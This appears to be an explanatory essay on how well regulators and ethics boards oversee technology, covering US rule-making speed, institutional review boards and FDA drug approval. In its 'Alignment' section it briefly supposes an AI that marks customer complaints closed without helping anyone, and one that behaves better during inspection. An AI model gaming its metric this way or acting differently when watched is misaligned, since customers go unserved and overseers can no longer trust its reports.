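# Can regulators and ethics boards govern complex technologies? The record in medicine, aviation, finance and AI

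## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

Modern states oversee hazardous technologies mainly through regulators and ethics boards. A regulator is a public body, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with legal power to set, apply or enforce rules on an industry. An ethics board is a committee that judges whether planned research or a product is acceptable. Some organisations set up these boards voluntarily, and some laws require them. In the United States, for example, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects before it starts.

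Rule-making is the process by which a legislature or agency writes binding requirements. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written public comments, and then publishes a final, binding version. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites an estimate that agency officials write more than 90% of modern American laws. Approval regulation goes further by barring a firm from selling a product until a regulator has accepted test evidence about it. Medicines are regulated this way, and some people want the same for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though it lists groundwork that governments would have to do first.

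Whether such institutions "work" involves three questions: whether they reduce harm, what burdens they impose in money, delay and products never made, and whether they can keep up with the technology. An institution can do well on one and badly on another. A drug agency might prevent thousands of poisonings but hold up good medicines for years, and a cheap rule that was effective for the machines of 1990 may be irrelevant to those now on sale. Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but an agency that acts quickly can still write useless rules.

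### Two errors, and who takes the blame

A reviewer can make a mistake in either direction.

| | Product does more harm than good | Product does more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer lets it through** | False approval: people come to harm | Correct approval |
| **Reviewer blocks or delays it** | Correct rejection: the harm never happens | False rejection: people go without the benefit |

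For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard means fewer false approvals and more false rejections. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather, and delaying a good product is a partial false rejection.

Officials who want to avoid trouble have reason to lean towards refusal, because they are more easily blamed for approving a harmful product than for holding back a useful one. If a regulator approves a drug that injures people, the injured can be identified and can sue, and legislators can summon whoever signed the approval. If the regulator holds back a drug that would have saved lives, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so the loss shows up only in statistics. *The Drug Regulation Act*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1974 estimate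 that the 1962 amendments to US drug law had cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60%. Even if the estimate is right, we can't tell from it which patients were affected or how many of the missing drugs would have been any good.

Legislators do sometimes investigate delay. In *FDA Drug Approval*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told a House subcommittee that approval took 20 months on average and that some important drugs had received approval abroad in less time.

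Delaying a safety rule can also have identifiable victims. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents had urged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, to write a rule against combustible dust explosions. Two years later OSHA still had no rule, and a sugar-dust explosion at a refinery near Savannah killed 14 workers. That does not prove that a rule would have saved them. But an agency that leaves a hazard unregulated has in effect approved it, so acting slowly in such cases is the opposite of being cautious.

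### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

A medical trial compares people who got a treatment with people who did not. A national regulator usually covers everyone, so there is no untreated group, and researchers instead compare countries, or the years before and after a rule. They also can't directly count the crashes and poisonings that regulation prevented.

Legislatures often act after a disaster, which also makes the effect of rules harder to measure. In 1968 an explosion at the Farmington coal mine killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year, partly in response. According to Yackee and Yackee, the federal Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. Deaths tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year whatever the government does, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of new rules.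 Comparing industries can understate it, because governments regulate dangerous industries most heavily, and heavy regulation therefore tends to coincide with more accidents.

The regulation of American steamboats is a success story with the same weakness. Steamboat boilers often exploded in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1852 Congress created a board of inspectors who could write rules for boilers and license the people who ran them. According to Pierce (2012) in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, which draws on the historian Jerry Mashaw, the board took the steps needed to reduce explosions within five years. The board probably helped, but boilers may also have been improving anyway.

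A fair test also needs a realistic comparison. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns against what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, which means judging an imperfect arrangement against an ideal one instead of one that could exist. Dickinson directs this warning at people who propose new technology laws, but it applies equally to their opponents if they compare a flawed regulator with courts and markets that never fail.

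### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and the rules written for it when the technology changes faster. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, gives three causes in an essay for The Bridge (2018). First, digital components get better and cheaper at the same time, and inventors keep recombining them. As an example, he notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. Second, the public soon expects the new products, which makes it hard for officials to take them away. Third, the American government keeps adding new rules to old ones until it can barely adapt.

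Thierer's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and one of his examples is poor. He says the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft ended weakly because the market moved too fast, with the Firefox and Chrome browsers emerging as competitors while the case dragged on. But Microsoft agreed to settle with the government in 2001, before the releases of Firefox 1.0 in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. The general worry does not depend on that example. Gary Marchant, a law professor whom Dickinson quotes, wrote in 2020 that traditional rules for fast-moving technologies "are likely to be outdated before the ink dries", and that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate any of these technologies comprehensively. Thierer proposes "soft law", meaning industry standards, official guidance and other tools that agencies can revise quickly. He acknowledges that critics find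 soft law either too lax or too informal, but argues that the pacing problem leaves little choice.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have invested in the technology and formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A town that builds its suburbs around the car learns about the traffic after people have bought the houses. A regulator that kept pace with the industry would still face this dilemma, because it would not know the technology's effects early on.

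Approval regulation deals with the dilemma by requiring evidence before sale, and accepts that it will wrongly reject some products. Dickinson prefers to wait, arguing that general law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most new technologies case by case, while legislators who act early have to guess where the technology is going and tend to adopt the largest firms' guesses. Waiting seems reasonable where a court can remedy the harm afterwards, but much less so where the harm is vast or irreversible. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily undo, which is sound but helps little once a technology has spread.

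### Has American rule-making become too slow?

Half of the pacing problem is a claim about government that scholars have tested. In a 1992 article, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that US rule-making had "ossified". On this view, courts, presidents and Congress had added so many demands to the process since the mid-1970s that agencies could no longer issue rules in reasonable time, or gave up trying. Proponents mostly blame judges. Under "hard look" review, judges may strike down a rule that an agency has not justified in detail, so agencies spend years building a record that will survive a lawsuit. The thesis is widely believed, and Dickinson relies on it in 2026, citing McGarity.

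Yackee and Yackee, a law professor and a political scientist, tested the thesis with a before-and-after comparison. Their work was partly funded by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. They collected the 2,792 proposals that the US Department of the Interior opened to public comment between 1950 and 1990 and matched them with 2,718 final rules. The department suited the test because its main agencies existed throughout the period and handled subjects ranging from grazing to endangered species. If the thesis held, the department's rulemaking should have got worse after 1975.

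| Interior Department rules | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | almost 89% | almost 88% |
| Final within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

Rulemaking became considerably slower, but the department issued over 50% more rules per year than before and abandoned hardly any more of its proposals. About 90% of rules were final within two years. Only 17, under 1%, took five years or longer, whereas McGarity had suggested that five years might be the average. The study also did not find that agencies were using press releases and internal orders to avoid the formal process, although it describes that part of the test as preliminary.

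Some of the extra time also went into fuller responses to public comments. A final rule from 1959 dealt with the public's views in one sentence. A 1986 rule about structures and signs in a Washington park came with nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering the comments.

Pierce accepted the data but argued that they were irrelevant, because they covered only the time after an agency published a proposal and agencies do most of the work before then. In a study of 90 rules by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Wendy Wagner and colleagues had found an average of 4 years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce also argued that the sample was too broad. In his view, ossification affects only the hundred or so economically significant rules a year that provoke high-stakes disputes, and averaging them with routine rules hides the effect. Finally, he disputed the dividing line,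 because courts had begun to burden agencies well before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978.

Pierce's objection about the clock is strong, but he overreaches when he applies the ratio from the EPA's air-pollution rules to the Interior Department and infers that most of its rules really took six to eight years. Nobody knows whether a hunting regulation needs as much preparation as a limit on toxic emissions. The Yackees' own figures do support his point about contested rules. In the later period, the Fish and Wildlife Service completed fewer than 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with virtually all its other rules. The study also could not detect rules that an agency was afraid to propose.

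Pierce conceded that nobody had systematic data on the big rules, but some has appeared since. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) calculated that economically significant rules completed in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, and those completed in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8. The group's press release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), gave 2.4 years as the usual time. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation, and an average over completed rules rises whenever agencies finish a batch of old ones, so the trend is less certain than the level. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA's standards between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than 7 years on average.

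Wider surveys support scepticism about ossification. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. Their survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), again found many rules, apparently issued quickly, though the leaders may overstate their agencies' speed. White House review, often blamed for delays, typically takes about two and a half months according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, a small part of a process that lasts years.

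Most plausibly, ordinary US rules take months or a couple of years once proposed, and important, contested ones often take several years in total. The time depends heavily on the agency. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act helps them by requiring regular reviews of certain standards, a requirement that OSHA's statute lacks. Agencies can move fast in emergencies, and GAO counted 55 major rules that they expedited in response to COVID-19. These findings also predate a 2024 Supreme Court decision that, as *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025) recounts, ended forty years of judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they apply. That could make ambitious rules harder to defend. Two years may also be quick for a rule on park signs but slow for one on frontier AI, because a developer replaces its best model several times in that period.

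### Alignment, and what to ask of each case

AI poses a further difficulty because the system under review may not be aligned. An aligned system reliably pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Suppose a company uses an AI system to handle customer complaints and trains it to close as many as possible. The system might learn to mark complaints as closed without helping anyone, and an inspector who checked only the number closed would pass it. Inspectors also cannot assume, as they can with a boiler, that the system will behave no better during an inspection than at other times.

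Drug trials, airliners, bank balance sheets and AI models have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to the institutions that oversee them. Did anyone measure harm, or only paperwork? Who did the checking: the regulator's staff, an outside firm, or the company that wanted to sell the product? Who could stop the activity, and did they ever do so? When something went wrong, what did the people in charge change?

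## Ethics boards for research on human subjects

About 2,300 institutional review boards operate in the United States. Congress made such boards a condition of federal funding for health research half a century ago, so there has been enough time to assess whether they work.

### The abuses that led to review

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, to record how syphilis develops. The researchers enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men. This continued until the Associated Press reported on the study in 1972, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Other American researchers had injected patients with cancer cells and infected disabled children with hepatitis.

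Some review already existed. According to SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the US health department on research protections, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for its own research hospital in 1953 and extended them in 1966 to the institutions it funded. The Tuskegee study continued despite these guidelines. In 1969 federal health officials convened a panel of doctors to consider the study, and the panel advised them to continue it. The study ended because of a whistleblower and a reporter, and the case led Congress to require more expert review, although such review had failed to stop the study.

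The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions that applied for the health department's research money to set up an institutional review board (IRB). It also created a commission to identify ethical principles for research on human subjects, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means minimizing harm and maximizing benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, so that scientists don't pick subjects merely because they are easy to recruit.

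Federal agencies wrote these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates. Whether either set of rules applies depends on who pays for the research or what product it involves. Privately funded research on a new surgical technique may therefore fall outside both, however risky the operation.

### One protocol, from submission to approval

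Suppose a cardiologist at a university hospital wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. She writes a protocol and a consent form for the patients to sign. The protocol sets out whom she will recruit, what she will do to them and how she will watch for harm. She sends both documents to the ethics board's office, where staff check that the file is complete and decide how much review the study needs. Anonymous surveys are usually exempt, and a single experienced board member can approve many low-risk studies through "expedited" review. A trial of an experimental drug, like hers, goes to the full board.

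The board has at least five members from varied backgrounds. A majority must attend, including at least one person who is not a scientist, and members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. The members ask whether the cardiologist has kept the risks as low as she can, whether the consent form tells patients enough to decide, and whether she is choosing patients fairly. They can approve the protocol, demand changes or refuse it, and if they refuse, the university's leaders cannot overrule them. Once she has approval, she may enroll patients, but she must report unexpected problems, and the board reviews the trial again at least once a year.

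Ethics boards do nearly all of this work by reading documents. Board members read the consent form, but they are not usually in the room when a nurse explains it to a patient.

### What researchers have measured

In *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), Abbott and Grady gathered 43 studies of American boards. Boards that received the same protocol often treated it very differently, and review took from a week to more than thirty weeks. None of the studies measured whether review protects research participants.

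A wider search, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), found 198 studies of ethics review, published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial of any review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way. Most of the studies (147) examined administrative processes, and seven examined research participants.

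The inconsistency is easiest to see when many boards receive the same protocol. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a study of nurses through the approval process at 14 hospitals. The 716 nurses noted small operational failures on pocket cards for ten shifts and later filled in a survey. The researchers had no contact with patients. The University of Texas board in San Antonio had already approved the study. The coordinators sent every hospital a ready-made application and consent form, and invited each local board to accept the Texas approval instead of doing its own review.

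Only one of the 14 boards accepted. The other 13 reviewed the study themselves, and two of them took it to a full board meeting. Twelve hospitals required written consent from the nurses, while two allowed verbal consent. No board required changes to the standard protocol or consent form.

| Stage of the nurse study | Average working days |
|---|---|
| From receiving the kit to applying to the board | 45 |
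| From applying to approval | 14 |
| From approval to starting the study | 30 |

The boards' reviews took about a sixth of the total time. Some of the 45 days before review went on preparing the application, but two hospitals had put the study off while they dealt with other things, and without them the figure falls to 33. The local boards did some good. They were concerned about supervisors' role in getting consent, and the researchers agreed to keep supervisors out of it, since a nurse may find it hard to refuse in front of her boss. That change may not have required 13 separate reviews, however. This was also close to a best case, because the study was harmless and most of the paperwork was done in advance.

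Drug trials take longer to approve. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues analysed 807 drug and device trials at five University of California campuses in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (2017). Much of the delay came from other committees, such as those that check biological hazards or work out which costs to bill to insurers. The median time to approval was 58 days at the three campuses where few trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and 85 days at the two where half of the trials did. Among the large late-stage trials, three boards handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews, which suggests that much of the delay comes from particular boards and not from the rules.

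The California boards seemed to improve quickly once their directors received monthly figures. The median review time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the study counted only trials that were both submitted and approved during 2014. A trial submitted in September and approved the following spring was left out. Caligiuri and colleagues also warn that a fast review is not necessarily a good one, and they did not try to measure quality.

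Nobody knows how much ethics review burdens research. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, collected 52 studies with data on costs. They concluded that the burden is real, but that the evidence was too thin to estimate its size or to guide reform. The exception was research at several centres, where they thought repeated local review was likely to be burdensome. They also found that boards had sometimes demanded contradictory changes to identical protocols. Some disagreement about ethics is natural, but when one board demands a change that another forbids, they are probably not both protecting participants.

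### Who checks the boards

In 2009 GAO investigators invented a medical device, wrote a protocol for testing it on people, and approached three independent boards, which have no ties to the institutions that do or pay for the research. One approved the protocol. That board then agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the health department that oversees boards. OHRP officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual and did not think doing so was worthwhile.

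Three boards are far too few to give an error rate, but almost no academic study had tested boards by giving them a protocol that they ought to reject. The test also exposed a weakness in the market for review, since a sponsor who can choose among boards needs approval from only one.

By 2023 the Government Accountability Office was examining how closely the government oversees the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections had about 21 staff, including three or four in its compliance division, and aimed to do three to four routine inspections a year.

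| Inspections, 2010 to 2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards under its oversight (2021) | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Inspections completed | 1,599 (average 133 a year) | 88 (average 7 a year) |
| What inspectors look at | Up to 3 protocols, plus minutes and procedures | 30 to 50 studies, plus one or two live board meetings |
| What they found | Violations serious enough for official action in 4% of inspections | Violations by the board in 52% of inspections not prompted by a complaint |

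The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the FDA figure covers only its most serious category. Still, a team of eight to ten OHRP inspectors that reads dozens of files and sits in on a meeting will probably notice problems that an FDA inspector who reads three files would miss. In its warning letters, the FDA most often cited boards for poor minutes and missing written procedures. Those failings matter, but a board that avoids them can still approve a dangerous study.

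Neither agency had ever assessed whether boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending it since 1998. Some of the difficulty in assessing them is real, because a board is one safeguard among several, alongside the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital, so a trial in which nobody is harmed is weak evidence that the board worked. When officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a national database of injuries and illnesses among research subjects, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such figures would be valid.

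GAO made four recommendations, and the health department agreed with all of them. One was to convene experts to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and to adopt any that seemed appropriate. In October 2023 SACHRP advised more money for inspections and more use of training, accreditation and peer review, while admitting that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". A year later a public panel discussed four ways of measuring effectiveness. The department adopted none of them, but GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented", reasoning that convening the experts had met its intent.

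As of December 2025, the other three were still open, though two had been partly addressed. OHRP blamed staff cuts for its slow progress. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it could manage.

### The Michigan checklist

Doctors in intensive care often run a tube into a large vein near the heart, and these tubes can cause deadly blood infections. In the mid-2000s Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with intensive-care units across Michigan on a short list of precautions. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove tubes patients no longer needed. Pronovost and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that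 the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to zero within three months.

The Johns Hopkins board had classed the project as exempt from further review. Patel and colleagues recount that, after the results came out, OHRP decided Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full board approval and the patients' consent. Hopkins stopped collecting data, and plans to extend the programme to other states stalled. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, attacked the decision in the *New York Times*, and a public outcry followed. In February 2008 OHRP announced that hospitals were free to use the checklist, and that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review without individual consent.

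The problem arose from the definition of research, which under federal rules covers any systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that tells its doctors to wash their hands is managing its staff and needs no permission, but if it also counts infections in order to publish the result, it is doing research on human subjects. OHRP's objection therefore had little to do with danger to patients. It is also hard to see why patients should have had to consent to their doctors washing their hands.

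The federal overseer made this false rejection by overruling an ethics board that had judged the case correctly. Nobody has counted the infections that the pause caused. Hospitals that already used the precautions could continue, so most of the harm probably came from slower adoption elsewhere. Boards still had reason to see the asymmetry of blame in this case, since an exemption might get a university into trouble years later, while an unnecessary full review almost never would.

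OHRP has also faulted a board for being too lenient. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites took part in a trial called SUPPORT, which assigned premature babies to a lower or a higher range of blood oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower range developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died, and paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent forms approved by the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had not described the reasonably foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. It then put enforcement on hold until it could explain to boards what "reasonably foreseeable" means. Draft guidance appeared in 2014, but according to GAO the agency was still finalising it in January 2023, which may help explain why boards apply the standard differently.

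### The case against the system

In *From Oversight to Overkill*, as summarised by Jason Crawford (2023), the doctor Simon Whitney argues that the original boards worked well for almost 25 years. Then a subject died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, and federal officials shut down research there and at about a dozen other centres, often over trivial infractions. Universities responded by handing the real power to administrators whose job was to avoid trouble. One board wanted people in the middle of a heart attack to read and sign a four-page consent form. Another wanted a study of skin bacteria to warn of smallpox, which no longer exists in the wild.

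Crawford dates the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study, to 1998, but she died in 2001. The crackdown began before her death, and SACHRP traces it to congressional hearings in 1997, after which federal agencies suspended several boards or took similar action against them. These dates weaken the story of a single panic, but Whitney's main point still holds because boards did become more defensive after federal officials started closing down research.

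Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He argues that the system does more harm than good and that better staff or clearer guidance would not fix it. Boards decide what scientists may ask and whom they may ask, but without the usual restraints on officials, such as precise rules, published reasons and a right of appeal. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar argument in economic terms, that boards have bureaucratic incentives to impose burdens on other people.

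Crawford uses IRBs as one example in an argument against review and approval in general. He argues that governments tend to require permission in advance after a disaster, and that reviewers stay cautious because they are blamed more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. Repealing a rule looks like not caring about safety, so the rules only get stricter. He suggests liability as one alternative. Early in the twentieth century, changes in the law made employers pay more reliably for injuries at work, and he credits the safety engineering that followed with cutting injury rates by around 90%.

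This argument only partly fits research ethics. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule exempted more kinds of study and ended yearly re-review for many low-risk ones, so rules can loosen, though it took a quarter of a century. Liability is also a poor remedy for what happened at Tuskegee, because people can sue only if they know they were wronged, and the researchers hid the truth from the men in the study for decades. Liability might work better for an injury in a drug trial, where the patient knows about the trial and the sponsor has money.

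Crawford also repeats an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that boards save "a tiny handful of people per year" while causing 10,000 to 100,000 deaths through delay, at a cost of $1.6 billion. Boards may well cause more deaths than they prevent, because if a treatment that saves thousands of lives a year arrives a year late, thousands of people die. But the estimate should not persuade anyone, because both the deaths caused and the lives saved are unknown. Silberman and Kahn could not find enough data to estimate even the ordinary burden of review, and nobody has measured how many people boards protect.

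Other critics want to keep the boards but speed them up. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) proposes a code of conduct, the Mudd Code, which institutions could adopt alongside the Belmont principles to make reviews quicker and more predictable. This approach seems to fit the evidence better, because the evidence that boards waste effort is much stronger than the evidence that they cause deaths.

### The defence, and an argument about dying patients

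Defenders of the boards point out that before review was mandatory, respectable scientists did terrible things to people who did not know what was happening, and that nothing on the scale of Tuskegee has come to light in federally regulated research since. This is some evidence for the boards, but after 1972 patients also became less deferential, journalists more suspicious and lawyers more interested, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement is due to the boards.

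Defenders can also argue that boards deter unethical studies. Researchers who know a board will review their protocols have a reason not to propose studies it would refuse. A low rejection rate could therefore mean that a board is useless or that it has deterred the studies that deserved rejection. Some experts have suggested sending boards flawed mock protocols, which would at least test whether they can spot a bad study.

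The most recent dispute concerns terminally ill patients. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), Joshua Pearce, an academic at Western University in Ontario, argued that slow review leads to deaths and that these patients should have much more say over the risks they take in trials. Robert Steel and Min-Fu Tsan replied, and Pearce answered both in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026).

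Steel shared much of Pearce's frustration but doubted his remedy. By Pearce's account, Steel argued that some paternalism is justified, that patients might struggle to judge technical evidence, and that new forms of patient governance could add bureaucracy. Pearce thought Steel's strongest arguments were about the effects on other people. If patients can get an experimental drug outside a trial, researchers take longer to learn whether it works, and others may have to share the cost. Pearce replied that he wants wider access inside trials, with independent safety monitors, and that drug companies could pay the early costs. This answers part of the objection, but companies may offer less access if they have to pay for it.

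Pearce also argued that if a terrorist infected every member of an ethics board with a fatal disease, the members would surely start meeting more often and accepting more risk. They probably would, but this shows how people choose when they are desperate, and patients' desperation is one of the reasons for having a board. His other example, the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines, does not show that ethics review is dispensable, because those trials went through it too.

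Tsan defended the existing system more directly. Cox (2025), in a peer review of his earlier work, calls him a leading advocate of performance measures for boards, so he is hardly indifferent to evidence. According to Pearce, he made four claims:

- Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials.
- A recent rule requiring a single board for multi-site studies had removed the delays that several boards used to cause.
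- Pearce had fallen for the "therapeutic misconception", the mistaken belief that a research study is treatment designed for the patient's own benefit.
- The Right to Try Act, a 2018 law that lets dying patients seek unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, already gives enough access.

Pearce has the stronger case on the first point. He cites a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which is good evidence that some of the wait was unnecessary. His other figures are weaker evidence. A median of 216 days between a study's opening call and a central board's approval includes the time researchers spent preparing, and a median of 784 days to open a site in a stroke trial covers the whole regulatory process. He also notes that only a handful of patients a year have used the Right to Try Act, partly because no company has to supply the drug, while thousands use the FDA's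 older "expanded access" route.

The therapeutic misconception is a mistake that patients make, and Pearce fairly objects that he has not made it himself. But he wants patients to have more authority over their own risks, so it matters a great deal whether they make it. His broader conclusion, that delays by boards kill more people than boards protect, has the same gap as Alexander's estimate. His argument about the terminally ill also does not apply to healthy volunteers, who gain little from a faster trial and have much more to lose if it goes badly.

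### One board for many hospitals

Tsan's remaining claim concerns the use of a single board for studies at several sites, the biggest recent change to the system. In 2016 NIH announced that it expected this of the studies it funded, and in 2020 the revised Common Rule required it for research that the health department supports at more than one institution. Under such a rule, the nurse study would have had one review instead of 14. The FDA proposed changes to its own rules in 2022 and was considering how a similar requirement could work.

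The rule has dealt with part of the problem, because a study at 14 hospitals can now have one board's decision instead of 14 that might conflict. Yet Pearce cites several later studies in which hospitals still ran duplicate local checks or spent time negotiating agreements to rely on another institution's board. One of these studies concluded that many of the expected benefits had "yet to be realized". The rule also does not cover single-site studies or privately funded drug trials that fall only under the FDA's rules.

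It probably strengthens an existing shift from university boards to independent boards that charge for reviews. Independent boards reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, while mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of such boards. Some policymakers worry that boards will be less careful if they earn more by reviewing more. The FDA took official action after 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the boards' ethical judgement.

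Concentration also makes mistakes more serious. When every hospital reviewed a trial, one board might catch a risk that another had missed, but now one board's mistake can affect every site. Experts told GAO that hospitals have no way to judge the outside boards they must rely on. A 2024 FDA assessment found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards the agency had picked for inspection. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

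## Approval of drugs and medical software in the United States

An ethics board decides whether a drug trial may begin, but a company also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell the drug in the United States. This is the agency people mean when they call for an "FDA for AI". The FDA also reviews medical software, including AI, but asks for much less evidence than it does for drugs.

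### How a company gets a drug approved

In phase 1, a company that has tested a new drug on animals gives it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, it treats perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to help. In phase 3, it enrols hundreds or thousands of patients and randomly assigns them to the drug or to a comparison, which may be a placebo. The company then sends its results to the FDA, which does not normally run trials itself but has its doctors and statisticians check the company's analysis.

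The burden of proof is on the company, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, though it often accepts fewer and shorter ones through its faster routes.

A trial can mislead because patients on a useless drug may do better by luck. A trial therefore usually succeeds only if a drug that does nothing would produce such a good result at most 2.5% of the time. This threshold is "one-sided" because it counts only luck in the drug's favour. The chance that a useless drug passes two such trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. Companies choose the number of patients to give a trial an 80% or 90% chance, called its power, of detecting a drug that works as well as they hope. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical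 Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes all these figures as conventional.

The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug succeeds in a trial, not the share of successful drugs that are useless. Suppose companies test 100 drugs in one trial each, and 20 of them work. With 80% power, 16 of those 20 succeed, and so do 2 of the 80 useless ones (2.5%). Two of the 18 successful drugs, or 11%, are therefore useless. This share depends heavily on how many of the tested drugs work.

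### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more until reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. The company then withdrew its application, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award.

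A critical history from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide. It argues that the agency might well have approved the drug eventually, and quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the stricter law Congress passed afterwards would not have kept it out. They may be right. Kelsey's questions delayed the drug long enough for other countries to discover the harm. That is a good argument for a regulator that can make a company wait, although American babies were protected partly because the drug had already harmed babies in Europe.

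Before 1962, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and put human trials under FDA supervision. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to calculate whether patients gained. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Critics of the FDA still cite this fall of about 60%.

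Drug discovery might have slowed even without the law, so Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. He then estimated that patients had lost far more by missing good drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

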